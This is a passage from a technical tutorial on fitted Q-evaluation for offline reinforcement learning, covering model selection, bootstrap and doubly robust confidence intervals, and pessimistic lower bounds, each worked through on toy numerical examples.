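For the two algorithms that imitate the log, FQE's rank correlation was above 0.9 on most tasks, and the best of its top five policies was often almost as good as the best policy overall. For D4PG on the humanoid tasks, the correlation was low and FQE still overestimated the values substantially. The overestimation also worsened the ranking of all 256 policies together, because overestimated policies can rank above better ones.

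The Q-functions the algorithms learned during training gave worse value estimates than FQE. On the humanoid tasks, they made D4PG look like the best algorithm when it was the worst. FQE reduced this overestimation by fitting a new Q-function to the fixed policy, but it used the same data. If training has steered a policy toward actions that one network overestimates, another network trained on the same log may overestimate them too, since neither has data on those actions.

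The results therefore support using FQE to rank policies that stay close to the log. They don't show that the ranking remains reliable when it includes a policy that departs further from the log. Paine and colleagues also did not study how much data is enough, or how the policy that produced the log affects the results.

### Good features can still be unstable

Neural networks can learn good features and still show the instability of the two-state example. In 2021, Ruosong Wang and colleagues took features from networks already trained on the same task and used them for evaluation from logged data, in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*. Errors grew substantially, and the methods were stable only when the log was very close to what the target policy would produce.

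This fits the theory. Training a network to predict one policy's values may produce features that satisfy realizability, but it does not ensure Bellman completeness or improve coverage.

### Why a low loss can hide a large error

FQE's training loss only measures how well the network fits the current targets, which are computed from the previous round's predictions. Suppose a process alternates between states A and B, all rewards are zero and γ = 0.99, so the true values are zero. If the initial prediction is 10 in both states, the first targets are 9.9. A network that fits its targets exactly has zero training loss in every round, but after 100 rounds its predictions are still 3.66.

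It seems better to compute the Bellman error of the final function, but this can also mislead. Here are two candidates for the same process:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Values of A and B | 10, 10 | 1, −1 |
| Size of the value error | 10 | 1 |
| Bellman errors at A and B | 0.1, 0.1 | 1.99, −1.99 |
| Mean squared Bellman error | 0.01 | 3.96 |

If we chose the candidate with the lower Bellman error, we would pick Candidate 1, whose values are ten times further from the truth. More data would not help, because these Bellman errors are exact and cover both states.

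The Bellman error compares a state's value with the discounted value of the next state. If the estimates for both states are too high by c, the errors mostly cancel, leaving (1 − γ)c. If the estimates are wrong in opposite directions, the errors add up. Consecutive states are often similar, and neural networks tend to give similar predictions for similar states, so such cancellation is probably common.

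Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues make this argument in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022), and add that many wrong Q-functions can have zero Bellman error on a finite log. Suppose the log of the one-state example contains only stop rows, but the target policy always chooses go. Every Q-function with Q(stop) = 0.9 × Q(go) then fits all the rows perfectly, so Q(go) = 100 and Q(stop) = 90 fit as well as the true values, 10 and 9.

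In practice, the Bellman error also has to be estimated. The squared one-step error on held-out rows is a poor estimate because of the double-sampling problem. In the earlier example where half of all episodes end after the first step, a wrong solution would have a lower squared error than the true values, even with unlimited held-out rows.

Biswas and colleagues show that validation can go badly wrong even without squaring individual errors. They fitted five versions of Mixed-AC to each dataset, each with a different mixture of one-step and two-step errors. They then multiplied each version's Bellman errors on held-out data by the test functions and scored the version by how far the averages were from zero. One score divided these averages by their estimated sampling noise. On the simple process, selecting by this score found the most accurate version in only 3% of repetitions, compared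 with 20% expected from random selection. The selected versions had a mean squared error of 0.819, compared with 0.148 for always using the one-step version and 0.118 for always choosing the best. The rank correlation between the score and the true error was −0.74 on the simple process and between −0.50 and 0.14 in the other environments. Selecting by another score, which used each version's own mixture of errors, worked better and found the most accurate version in 39% to 65% of repetitions.

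These tests compared versions of Mixed-AC, not FQE runs, but tuning FQE with a held-out Bellman score has the same problem. Paine and colleagues likewise found that the average one-step error ranked policies poorly. They suggest this is because the error reflects the quality of the Q-function more than the quality of the policy.

### Comparing candidate Q-functions in pairs

An analyst who runs FQE with several network sizes, learning rates and training lengths gets several Q-functions for the same target policy, and must choose between them using held-out rows from the log. A separate regression can estimate each candidate's Bellman error, but it also needs tuning. Pairwise methods avoid this extra tuning by using the other candidates to detect each candidate's errors.

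In the earlier one-state example, half the logged actions are go and half are stop, and the target policy always goes. Candidate Q₁ has the true values, 10 for go and 9 for stop. Candidate Q₂ gives 5 to both actions, as FQE does when its function class contains only constants.

Siyuan Zhang and Nan Jiang proposed one pairwise method for choosing policies in 2021. It adapts the method of Tengyang Xie and Nan Jiang that needs only realizability, and its core steps are:

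1. For a pair of candidates Q_i and Q_j, put two rows in the same group if Q_i gives them about the same value and Q_j does too.
2. Within each group, average the regression targets r + γQ_i(s′, π).
3. Calculate the root-mean-square difference between Q_i and these averages.
4. Repeat this for every Q_j, and use the largest difference as the score of Q_i. Choose the candidate with the lowest score.

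If we compare Q₂ only with itself, go and stop fall into the same group. Their average target is 5, so Q₂ seems perfect. If we compare it with Q₁, the actions fall into separate groups, with targets of 5.5 and 4.5, which each differ from Q₂ by 0.5. Q₁ has a difference of zero in every comparison, so the method chooses it. The method assumes at least one candidate is close to the true Q-function. It also needs the same strong form of coverage as Xie and Jiang's method.

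The Bellman tournaments of van der Laan and colleagues avoid grouping the rows. Their basic version works as follows:

1. For each held-out row, calculate the one-step error of candidate Q_i: e_i = Q_i(s, a) − r − γQ_i(s′, π).
2. For another candidate Q_j, calculate the difference h = Q_i − Q_j.
3. Average h(s, a) × e_i over the rows and take the absolute value.
4. Subtract a penalty, which is a quarter of the absolute average of h(s, a) × [h(s, a) − γh(s′, π)].
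5. Repeat this for every Q_j, and use the largest result as the score of Q_i. Choose the candidate with the lowest score.

For the true Q-function, Q^π, the one-step errors average to zero at every state and action, so they still average to zero after being multiplied by any function of the state and action. Testing a candidate Q_i for this property doesn't require squaring the errors, so the variance of the targets doesn't bias the test. The ideal multiplier is the candidate's own error, Q_i − Q^π, which is unknown, but Q_i − Q_j is close to it if another candidate Q_j is close to Q^π. The analyst doesn't know which Q_j is closest either, so the method tries them all and keeps the worst result.

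The penalty limits how much a comparison with a very bad candidate can hurt a good one. When no candidate is exactly right, a very bad Q_j makes h large, which could give a good Q_i a high score. But doubling h quadruples the penalty while only doubling the average in step 3.

In the example, Q₂ has one-step errors of −0.5 at go and 0.5 at stop, and it differs from Q₁ by −5 and −4. Multiplying each error by the corresponding difference gives 2.5 and −2, which average 0.25. Subtracting the penalty of 0.0625 gives Q₂ a score of 0.1875. Q₁ scores zero, so the method again makes the right choice.

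But the margin is small, because the contributions of go and stop nearly cancel. If go makes up four ninths of the rows, the contributions cancel exactly and both candidates score zero. The theory excludes this case by assuming coercivity. This means that for the difference h between any candidate and the best one, the average in step 4 is at least a fixed fraction κ of the mean square of h. The assumption holds with κ = 1 − γ if the log comes from a long run of the target policy itself, but it may fail if the log comes from a different policy.

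A weighted version removes this assumption by weighting the rows to match the target policy's discounted occupancy. In the example, stop rows get a weight of zero, and the score of Q₂ becomes 2.5 − 0.625 = 1.875 whatever the share of go rows. However, the analyst has to estimate the weights. Van der Laan and colleagues use another tournament to choose between candidate weight estimates.

For the unweighted version, they prove that the root-mean-square error of the chosen Q-function over the log is, with high probability, at most the sum of:

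- the error of the best candidate;
- 2/κ times the best candidate's root-mean-square Bellman error;
- a sampling error that shrinks with the number of held-out rows and grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates.

The guarantee is relative to the candidates, so if all 60 runs are bad, the tournament still chooses one of them and gives no warning. The factor 2/κ can also be large. It is 200 when γ = 0.99 and κ = 1 − γ.

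LSTD-Tournament (Pai Liu et al., 2025), a closely related method, multiplies the one-step errors by the candidate Q-functions rather than by the differences between them. Its guarantee weakens when two candidates are nearly the same, which is common when the runs have only slightly different settings.

Van der Laan and colleagues compared these methods using 3,200 held-out rows. The first three columns come from an existing benchmark for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 15 candidate Q-functions per case in the first two columns and five in the third. The last column uses the 60 FQE runs per case described above. Each number is the average absolute error in the policy value, measured in units of return in the Hopper columns and as a fraction of the range of policy values in the last column.

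| Selection method | Hopper, main test | Hopper, poor coverage | Hopper, model-based | 220 cases with FQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, unweighted | 1.78 | 5.26 | 1.25 | 0.599 |
| Tournament, weighted | 2.31 | 5.25 | 1.61 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 1.36 | 0.597 |
| LSTD-Tournament, unnormalised | 2.46 | 6.50 | 1.89 | 0.587 |
| Squared one-step error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 2.56 | 0.733 |

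Every pairwise method beat the squared one-step error in every column. On the main Hopper test, the unweighted tournament reduced the error by almost three quarters. With poor coverage, its error was about three times as large as on the main test, so selection doesn't make up for missing data.

The pairwise methods hardly differed in the last column, and their errors all remained large. Most of the FQE runs in these cases may have been poor, or all the selection rules may have missed the better runs. Either way, switching between these rules would not have fixed the problem.

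Weighting helped in another set of tests, where the log always contained some episodes from the target policy. Van der Laan and colleagues produced these logs by picking one of ten or eleven policies at random for each episode. The weighted tournament had the lowest average error at every number of held-out rows they report, as long as they first took the fifth root of the weights to make them less extreme.

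### Learning features that suit the Bellman operator

Another remedy is to train the network's features for evaluation, instead of hoping that features trained for something else will work. For linear functions of features φ(s, a), the Bellman operator gives

T^π(φᵀw) = E[r | s, a] + γ E[φ^π(s′) | s, a]ᵀw,

where φ^π(s′) is the average feature vector over the target policy's actions in the next state. The class is therefore Bellman complete if both the expected reward and the expected next features are linear functions of the current features. This gives something to train for: choose φ so that a linear regression on φ(s, a) predicts r and φ^π(s′) as well as possible.

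Setting all the features close to zero would make the next features trivially predictable, so the training also has to keep the features varied over the log. Jonathan Chang and colleagues developed a method of this kind in *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Offline Policy Evaluation* (2022). On control tasks with images, its accuracy was competitive with FQE's when evaluation began from the usual starting states, and better when it began from other states. The theory assumes that some network in the chosen class has features with the required property, an assumption the analyst can't verify from the log.

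Biswas and colleagues also train a network to predict the features of future states, but they use the predictions as test functions and leave the class of value functions unchanged. With one-step errors, adding these predictions reduced the mean squared error by 24% for the drawer, 83% for the button and 85% for the faucet, but made almost no difference for the door. The predictions describe what happens under the behaviour policy, so they may be less useful when the target policy would lead to quite different states.

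### Testing a run against known values

An analyst can detect some faults without knowing any policy's true value. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, every true Q-value lies between 0 and 10, so a prediction outside that range shows that something has gone wrong. Plotting the estimate against the number of rounds can also show whether it is settling or diverging. Paine and colleagues found that FQE was generally not very sensitive to the number of gradient steps, although it eventually diverged for D4PG policies on one pole-balancing task. Voloshin and colleagues report that iterative methods such as FQE typically did not converge on the hardest problems, which leaves the analyst to decide when to stop. A stable estimate is only partly reassuring, because a run can settle on the wrong value.

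A stronger test is to run FQE with the behaviour policy as the target and compare the result with the average discounted return of complete episodes in the log, which estimates the same value. A large gap reveals a problem with the function class, the training or the code. But the target and behaviour policies are the same in this test, so passing it is only weak evidence that FQE is accurate for other targets. For example, with constant functions and the coin-flipping log, FQE gives the exact value of 5 for the behaviour policy, but it also gives 5 for the policy that always goes, whose true value is 10.

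If the log comes from several policies and the analyst knows which one produced each episode, a better test is to leave one policy out. Suppose one policy chooses go 90% of the time and is worth 9, and another chooses it 10% of the time and is worth 1. The analyst removes the first policy's episodes, runs FQE on the rest with that policy as the target, and compares the estimate with the returns in the removed episodes. If FQE fits constant functions, the estimate is 1 instead of 9, so the analyst can see the error. With a separate entry for each action, the estimate is 9. Relying on this test for a new policy means assuming that the new policy is no harder to evaluate from the full log than the omitted policies were from the remaining episodes.

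A simulator allows wider tests because it can supply the true value of any policy. The analyst can generate a simulated log that resembles the real one, find the FQE settings that give the smallest errors on it, and use them on the real log. This assumes that the best settings carry over from the simulator to the real problem. The pilot runs of Biswas and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because the best FQE settings varied even between the four tasks with the same simulated arm. The best network width was 64 for the door and 128 for the other tasks, and the best number of rounds was 100 for the door and drawer and 50 for the button and faucet. With only five pilot runs per task, some of these differences may be due to chance.

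## How can a confidence interval be put around the estimate?

FQE produces a single estimate of a policy's value. A 90% confidence interval is a range around that estimate, computed so that if we collected many logs and repeated the calculation on each, 90% of the ranges would contain the true value.

The last step of FQE averages the predicted values over the initial states, and a standard error computed from those predictions leaves out any error in the fitted Q-function. Suppose half of 400 patients arrive mildly ill, with a predicted value of 9, and half arrive severely ill, with a predicted value of 1. The estimate is 5, and the predictions have a standard deviation of 4, which only describes how much patients differ. Dividing by √400 gives a standard error of 0.2, which is the error from having a sample of initial states instead of the whole population. If noise in the log has made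 every prediction 2 too high, the estimate is also 2 too high, but the standard error is still 0.2.

In the one-state example, every episode starts in the same state, so this standard error is always zero. To add noise, suppose the go action gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability instead of always giving 1. The policy that always goes still has a value of 10. If F is a table, the FQE estimate is ten times the average reward in the go rows. A log of 1,000 actions chosen by coin flip has about 500 such rows, so the true standard error, which the analyst has to estimate from one log, is 10/√500, or about 0.45.

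### Resampling whole episodes

The bootstrap, a general statistical method, uses the log as a stand-in for the process that produced it. Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, apply it to FQE as follows:

1. From the K logged episodes, draw K at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Run FQE on the resampled log, from the first round to the last, and record the estimate Ĵ*.
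3. Repeat this B times, and each time calculate Ĵ* − Ĵ, where Ĵ is the estimate from the original log.
4. For a 90% interval, find the 5th and 95th percentiles of these differences. Subtract the 95th percentile from Ĵ to get the lower end, and the 5th percentile to get the upper end.

The last step swaps the two tails. If Ĵ is 10 and the percentiles are −1 and 2, the interval runs from 8 to 11. The lower end is 8 because resampled estimates can exceed the original by 2, so the original may exceed the true value by 2. Hao and colleagues call this the percentile bootstrap, but many textbooks use that name for the range of the resampled estimates themselves, which here is 9 to 12. The two versions give different lower confidence bounds, so anyone who needs one has to know which version their software computes.

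Hao and colleagues assume that the distribution of initial states is known. If the analyst instead takes the initial states from the log, the estimate from each resampled log should use the initial states in that resampled log, so that the interval also accounts for sampling error in the initial states.

The method resamples episodes instead of single transitions because transitions from the same episode can depend on each other. Suppose a log covers 100 patients for 20 steps each, and an unrecorded trait gives half of them a reward of 1 at every step and the other half a reward of 0. The average reward has a standard error of 0.05, because the log contains only 100 independent observations. Resampling the 2,000 transitions separately would give a standard error of 0.011 and make the interval about 4.5 times too narrow.

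Resampling transitions can also make the interval too wide. Hao and colleagues compared the two approaches on Taxi, a small simulated problem in which a driver picks up and delivers passengers, using a very large log:

| | 90% interval | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| True error distribution | 2.49 to 3.82 | 0.16 |
| Resampling episodes | 2.45 to 3.73 | 0.16 |
| Resampling transitions | 2.01 to 4.09 | 0.39 |

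The paper attributes the difference to dependence within episodes, but this doesn't fully explain it. If the state is Markov and F is complete, the one-step errors at different steps of an episode are uncorrelated, and the paper's formula for the large-sample variance has no terms that combine different steps. The two approaches should therefore nearly agree on a large log. Resampling episodes is safer whatever caused the gap in Taxi, because it also captures the dependence that arises when the recorded state leaves out relevant information.

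### When the bootstrap works, and how well

Hao and colleagues prove that the method is consistent if F is linear, Bellman complete and able to represent the reward function, if the episodes are independent, and if the log varies in every direction of feature space. As the number of episodes grows, the distribution of Ĵ* − Ĵ approaches that of Ĵ − J(π), and the share of 90% intervals that contain the true value approaches 90%. Because FQE does not minimise a single objective, the usual bootstrap arguments are hard to apply, so the proof uses the equivalence between linear FQE and a model-based method.

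Hao and colleagues tested the intervals by simulating many logs, computing an interval from each, and counting how many contained the true value, measured with 10,000 runs of the target policy. The main test was Cliff Walking, a grid on which the agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff, with some randomness added to its moves. The share of intervals that contained the true value approached the nominal 90% as the number of episodes grew. The intervals were too narrow with 10 episodes, and they recommend the method for logs of more than 50 episodes.

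The intervals were almost as narrow as ones based on the true error distribution. They were much narrower than those from an older importance-sampling method, even when the target and behaviour policies were the same. The older method's intervals are wider because it uses concentration inequalities, which must hold for every distribution within a given range, including the worst one.

Hao and colleagues also tried neural networks on a simulator of sepsis treatment, where the actions are antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. They drew joint confidence regions for two policies, using logs of 100, 300 and 500 episodes, and marked the true values, but they give no coverage rate for the networks. In most of the tests, the behaviour policy was either the target policy or a version of it that sometimes acted at random, so the results may not carry over to a target policy that is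 very different from the behaviour policy.

The joint regions are useful for comparing policies because estimates from the same log tend to have correlated errors. If two estimates each have a standard error of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a standard error of √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.45, compared with 1.41 if they were independent. There can therefore be a clear difference between two policies even when their separate intervals are wide and overlap. One can measure this difference by running FQE for both policies on each resampled log and subtracting one estimate from the other.

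Refitting takes the most computation. To reduce it, Hao and colleagues first draw a small subset of the episodes without replacement, then resample K episodes from that subset. The error is now the difference between the estimates from the resampled log and from the subset. With 10,000 episodes and a subset of √10,000 = 100, each resampled log still counts as 10,000 episodes, so the spread has the right scale. It contains at most 100 distinct episodes, so a program can store each one once with a count. For linear FQE, this cut the running time by about a factor of ten. On Cliff Walking, subsets larger than √K were relatively safe.

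The saving in computing time is smaller for neural networks, because gradient steps take most of the time. Paine and colleagues used 250,000 steps per run, so 100 resampled logs would take 25 million steps for each policy. Training an ensemble of a few networks on the same log takes less computation, but the spread of their estimates does not have the same statistical meaning as the spread across resampled logs.

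### A formula for the variance

For large logs, there is also a formula for the variance of the FQE estimate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators*, extend it from linear functions to classes of functions that are smooth in their parameters. They consider a fixed number of steps H, with one regression per step. With N logged rows, the variance is approximately

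(1/N) × E_D[(Σ_h g_h(s, a) ε_h)²].

- ε_h is the one-step error of the true Q-function at step h: the predicted value minus the observed reward and the value of the next state. It averages zero, and its size reflects the randomness of rewards and transitions.
- g_h(s, a) is the weight of a row in the estimate of what the target policy earns at step h. In a table, it is the probability of that state and action under the target policy at step h, divided by its share of the log.

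In other classes, a row's weight depends on gradients, which measure how much each prediction changes when the parameters change. A row has a large weight if its gradient resembles the average gradient along the target policy's path and few other rows in the log have similar gradients. The variance is therefore high when the estimate for the target policy depends on rare rows with noisy outcomes.

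The same calculation works for the one-state example with noisy rewards if we discount the weights. The discounted weights add up to 20 for each go row and 0 for each stop row, and the one-step error of a go row is +1 or −1. The square of the total weight times the error averages ½ × 20² = 200, and dividing by 1,000 rows gives a variance of 0.2. The standard error is √0.2 ≈ 0.45, as before, and a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors, or 0.74, on each side of the estimate.

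An analyst could substitute the fitted functions for the unknown ones in the formula, but Zhang and colleagues recommend the bootstrap. Besides resampling episodes, they analyse a version that keeps every episode and gives each a random weight, for example from an exponential distribution. This helps when only one or two episodes contain an important action, because ordinary resampling leaves any given episode out of about 37% of the resampled logs, whereas exponential weights are always positive. If the weights' standard deviation differs from their mean, the spread of the bootstrap estimates has to be rescaled. For example, if the standard deviation is half the mean, the spread is half as large as it should be.

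Zhang and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance under the same assumptions, which include Bellman completeness, exact minimisation in every round and a unique set of correct parameters. The last assumption does not fit ordinary neural networks, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the function. The paper presents the theory as applicable to neural networks, but its main text has no experiments showing how accurate the intervals would be.

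### A bound for any sample size

The bootstrap and the variance formula are only approximate on a finite log. Duan and Wang derive a bound for linear FQE that holds at any sample size. It also doesn't require independent episodes. The rows can come from one long run under a policy that changed along the way, as long as they are in time order. With rewards between 0 and 1 and feature vectors of length at most 1, the discounted version guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

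|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ [1/(1 − γ)] × √(uᵀΣ̂⁻¹u) × B,

where

B = √(2λ) ω + 2√(2d ln(1 + N/(λd)) ln(2N²/δ)) + (4/3) ln(2N²/δ).

The vector u is the estimated discounted sum of the features that the target policy would encounter, and Σ̂ is the matrix from linear FQE, with penalty λ. The square root estimates how poorly the log covers the target policy. The number ω is the length of the longest weight vector that keeps all predictions between 0 and 1. FQE has already computed most of these quantities, so the bound takes little extra computation.

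The one-state example shows how wide the interval is. With 1,000 coin flips, the original rewards of 0 and 1, λ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the three factors are 10, 0.44 and 65. The bound is about 287, although the policy value can only lie between 0 and 10. Reducing the bound to 1 takes more than 600 million rows. FQE has almost no error in the original example because the rewards are fixed, but the bound depends on the rewards only through their range, so it must also hold for much noisier rewards.

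Hao and colleagues compared this bound with the bootstrap on a version of the Mountain Car task with random forces on the car, using 400 features. The bootstrap intervals covered the true value well and were much narrower.

### Correcting the estimate with weighted one-step errors

A narrow interval is little use if it surrounds the wrong number. Doubly robust estimation tries to correct the estimate itself. If f is any candidate Q-function, the error of its policy value is the average Bellman error over the target policy's visits, divided by 1 − γ. The correction estimates this error from the log and subtracts it:

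Ĵ_DR = Ĵ + [1/(1 − γ)] × (1/N) Σ_i ŵ(s_i, a_i) [r_i + γQ̂(s′_i, π) − Q̂(s_i, a_i)].

The term in square brackets is the observed one-step error. The weight ŵ(s, a) estimates w(s, a), the target policy's discounted occupancy of that state-action pair divided by the pair's share of the log. Because the errors are not squared, random transitions do not bias the average.

We can use this to correct the constant function, 5, that FQE fits to the coin-flipping log when the target policy always goes. The one-step error averages 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 0.5 on go rows and 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 on stop rows. The correct weights are 2 for go and 0 for stop, so the weighted average over the log is ½ × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Dividing by 0.1 gives a correction of 5. The new estimate is 5 + 5 = 10, the true value.

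The weights are rarely exact, so here are some other combinations:

| Q̂(go), Q̂(stop) | ŵ(go), ŵ(stop) | FQE estimate | Correction | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 2, 0 | 5 | +5 | 10 |
| 5, 5 | 1.6, 0.4 | 5 | +3 | 8 |
| 7.5, 7 | 1.6, 0.4 | 7.5 | +1.5 | 9 |
| 7.5, 7 | 1.8, 0.2 | 7.5 | +2 | 9.5 |
| 10, 9 | 1, 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5, 5 | 0, 2 | 5 | −5 | 0 |

Either a correct Q-function or correct weights are enough for the right answer, which is why the method is called doubly robust. If neither is exact, the remaining bias is

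[1/(1 − γ)] × E_D[(ŵ − w)(T^π Q̂ − Q̂)].

This multiplies the error in the weights by the Bellman error. Going from the second row of the table to the fourth halves both, which cuts the estimate's error from 2 to 0.5. But the last row shows that bad weights can make the estimate worse than plain FQE's.

An interval is easy to compute because the correction is an average over rows. With Q̂ and ŵ fitted on one part of the log and the correction calculated on another, the standard error is the standard deviation of the weighted errors divided by the square root of the number of rows. In the noisy version of the example, with the constant function, the correct weights and 1,000 fresh rows, the standard error is 0.47, so a 90% interval extends about 0.78 on each side of an estimate that is right on average. With the correct Q-function it would extend 0.74, so even a badly wrong Q-function reduces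 precision only slightly here.

For the interval to be valid on large logs, the remaining bias has to shrink faster than the standard error, which falls as 1/√N. Because the bias depends on the product of the errors in Q̂ and ŵ, it is enough for each error to fall somewhat faster than N^(−1/4). van der Laan and Kallus, citing Kallus and Uehara (2020), note that the doubly robust estimator also has the lowest possible variance under conditions of this kind. Kallus and Uehara's result requires the density ratios between the two policies to be bounded, which rules out target policies that reach states and actions the log doesn't cover.

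The confidence interval generally needs different weights from those van der Laan and Kallus use to stabilise the FQE regressions. Their weights are based on the visits the policy would make starting from the states in the log, so an analyst who reuses them will estimate the average error over those visits instead of the visits the policy makes from its actual initial states.

### Uncertainty about the mean is not the spread of returns

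All the intervals so far are for the policy value, which is an average return. Individual returns vary around it, and more data does not reduce that variation. In the noisy one-state example, the return of an always-go episode has a standard deviation of about 2.3, and around 5% of episodes return less than 6.2. If the FQE estimate is 10, the 95% lower confidence bound for the policy value is 9.26 with 1,000 rows and 9.93 with 100,000, but the 5th percentile of the returns stays at 6.2.

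Someone choosing a treatment may care about both. A treatment with a good average result can still harm one patient in twenty. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation*, extend FQE to estimate the whole distribution of returns for each state and action. Each round works like this:

1. For a logged row, take the previous round's distribution of returns in the next state, averaged over the target policy's actions.
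2. Multiply all the returns in this distribution by γ and add the observed reward. The result is the row's regression target, which is now a distribution instead of a number.
3. Fit a function that gives a distribution for each state and action, and is as close as possible to these targets on average.

Ordinary FQE uses squared error, which recovers the average target. For distributions, step 3 needs a distance that is smallest, on average, at the mixture of all the targets. Hong and colleagues show that a broad family called functional Bregman divergences has this property, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which corresponds to maximum likelihood. The Wasserstein distance, another common choice, does not work here because fitting to individual rows introduces a bias.

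Hong and colleagues tested several versions on seven Atari games with logs of up to 10,000 transitions. Most versions were more accurate than existing methods in most games, but one based on total variation distance, which lacks the required theoretical properties, failed. The target policy acted at random 30% of the time and the behaviour policy 40%, so the main tests needed little extrapolation. Further tests with poorer coverage led to similar conclusions. The theory again assumes completeness, this time for distributions. They suggest that violations of this assumption may explain why the versions did not rank in accuracy as the theory predicted.

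The 5th percentile of a fitted distribution describes how returns vary if the fit is right. It is not a lower confidence bound, because it does not allow for the fit being wrong. Suppose we use the original rewards and a class that has to give the actions go and stop the same distribution. On the coin-flipping log, the fitted distribution has a mean of 5 and a 5th percentile of about 3.1, whichever policy we evaluate. The policy that always stops is worth 0, so the percentile would be about 3.1 too high as a lower bound on its value. To get a confidence bound for a percentile, the analyst would have to estimate how much the fitted percentile varies from log to log, for example by resampling episodes and refitting.

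### What the intervals leave out

All of these methods except the doubly robust correction assume that the function class is adequate. If we fit constants to 1,000 rows of the noisy example, the bootstrap gives a 90% interval of about 4.55 to 5.45 for a policy worth 10. With 100,000 rows, the interval narrows to about 4.95 to 5.05. Every refit makes the same systematic error, so the spread does not reflect it. Zhang and colleagues say that without completeness their results still describe the statistical error, but the approximation error needs separate treatment.

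A much smaller bias can also make an interval unreliable. If the bias equals one standard error, a nominal 90% interval contains the true value only 74% of the time. Quadrupling the log halves the standard error but not the bias, and coverage falls to 36%. Quadrupling it again reduces coverage to about 1%. Intervals from a slightly inadequate function class can therefore have close to nominal coverage on a small log but far too little on a large one.

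Stopping too early has the same effect. Starting from zero and running ten rounds with the original rewards gives 6.51 instead of 10 on every resampled log, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

Missing data are also a problem. If the log contains only stop rows and the program leaves unvisited entries at zero, every bootstrap estimate for the policy that always goes is zero. Duan and Wang's bound does rise in this case, from 287 to about 650. But it only reflects gaps that show up in the chosen features, so it would not reveal that 8 mg is toxic in the earlier dosing example. Resampling doesn't help there either, because every resampled log has only 4 mg and 6 mg doses and every refit is a straight line through them. The doubly robust correction doesn't help because there are no 8 mg rows to average over.

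The experiments of Hao and colleagues do not measure how much the interval's coverage suffers when the function class is inadequate. The Cliff Walking experiment used a table, for which completeness holds. The Mountain Car experiment is a slightly harder test because its 400 features are unlikely to be exactly complete, but a class that rich probably comes close.

An analyst whose log comes from several known policies can test the intervals by leaving out one policy at a time, as with single estimates. With ten policies and 90% intervals, about nine intervals should contain the value of the policy left out. The average return in that policy's own episodes is only a noisy estimate of its value, so the comparison has to allow for the standard error of that average. If only five or six intervals contain the value, the method is producing intervals that are too narrow or in the wrong place, and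 there is little reason to trust its interval for a new policy.

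## How does minimising over plausible Q-functions give a pessimistic estimate?

The bootstrap and the doubly robust correction both start from one fitted Q-function. Another approach keeps every function in the class F that is consistent with the log, calculates the policy value each one implies, and reports the lowest. Suppose three Q-functions fit a hospital's records about equally well and imply values of 4, 6 and 7 for a new dosing rule. The pessimistic estimate is 4, even if the function that implies 7 fits slightly better.

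In each round, FQE minimises squared prediction error to find one function. The pessimistic method uses prediction error only to decide which functions to keep, then minimises the policy value over them. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) developed this method in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* to learn policies, by choosing the policy with the highest pessimistic estimate. Evaluating one fixed target policy requires only the step that computes its pessimistic estimate.

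### Deciding which functions are plausible

The true Q-function has a Bellman error of zero everywhere, so a plausible candidate is one whose Bellman error seems small. The average squared one-step error is a poor measure of this because of the double-sampling problem, so Xie and colleagues use the correction of Antos and colleagues, which subtracts the loss of the best competing predictor:

Ê(f) = L(f; f) − min_{g∈F} L(g; f),

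where L(g; f) is the mean squared error of g in predicting the targets that f sets. If some g predicts f's targets much better than f does, then f violates its own Bellman equation. If none does, the error that remains is probably noise. Ê(f) is never negative because f is one of the competitors.

In the earlier example with states A and B, minimising the squared one-step error gave values of 0.32 and 0.71 instead of the true 0.45 and 1. Subtracting the best competitor's loss corrects this:

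| Values of A and B | Squared one-step error per episode | Best competitor's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 1 (true) | 0.2025 | 0.2025 | 0 |
| 0.32, 0.71 | 0.144 | 0.103 | 0.042 |

The wrong candidate has a lower squared error only because its targets vary less. Once we remove the variance, its error at B shows up.

### The lowest value in the version space

The version space F_ε is the set of functions in F with Ê(f) ≤ ε, for some threshold ε. With J_f(π) again standing for the policy value that f implies, the pessimistic estimate is

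J⁻(π) = min_{f∈F_ε} J_f(π).

The proof that this is a lower confidence bound takes three steps:

1. Suppose F contains the true Q-function, Q^π. Since T^π Q^π = Q^π, no function predicts the targets of Q^π better on average than Q^π itself. A competitor can beat it on the log only by fitting noise.
2. Set ε just above the largest advantage that fitting noise is likely to give. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, Q^π is in F_ε.
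3. If Q^π is in F_ε, the minimum over F_ε cannot exceed the value that Q^π implies, which is J(π).

In the one-state example, the policy that always chooses go is worth 10. Suppose F contains every pair of numbers between 0 and 10, and the threshold allows a mean squared Bellman error of 0.01 over the log. If go makes up a share p of the rows, and we write x for f(go), the Bellman error at go is x − (1 + 0.9x) = 0.1(x − 10). Setting f(stop) = 0.9x makes the error at stop zero, so the whole allowance is available for go:

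p × 0.01(x − 10)² ≤ 0.01.

The lowest x that satisfies this is 10 − 10√(0.01/p).

| Share of go rows | Bellman error at go | Lowest plausible function: go, stop | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.14 | 8.59, 7.73 | 8.59 |
| 0.05 | −0.45 | 5.53, 4.98 | 5.53 |
| 0.01 | −1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.01, the lowest plausible function assigns "go" a value of 0. One row in a hundred contradicts it, but that is just within the allowance. The bound is still 0 if the log has no "go" rows.

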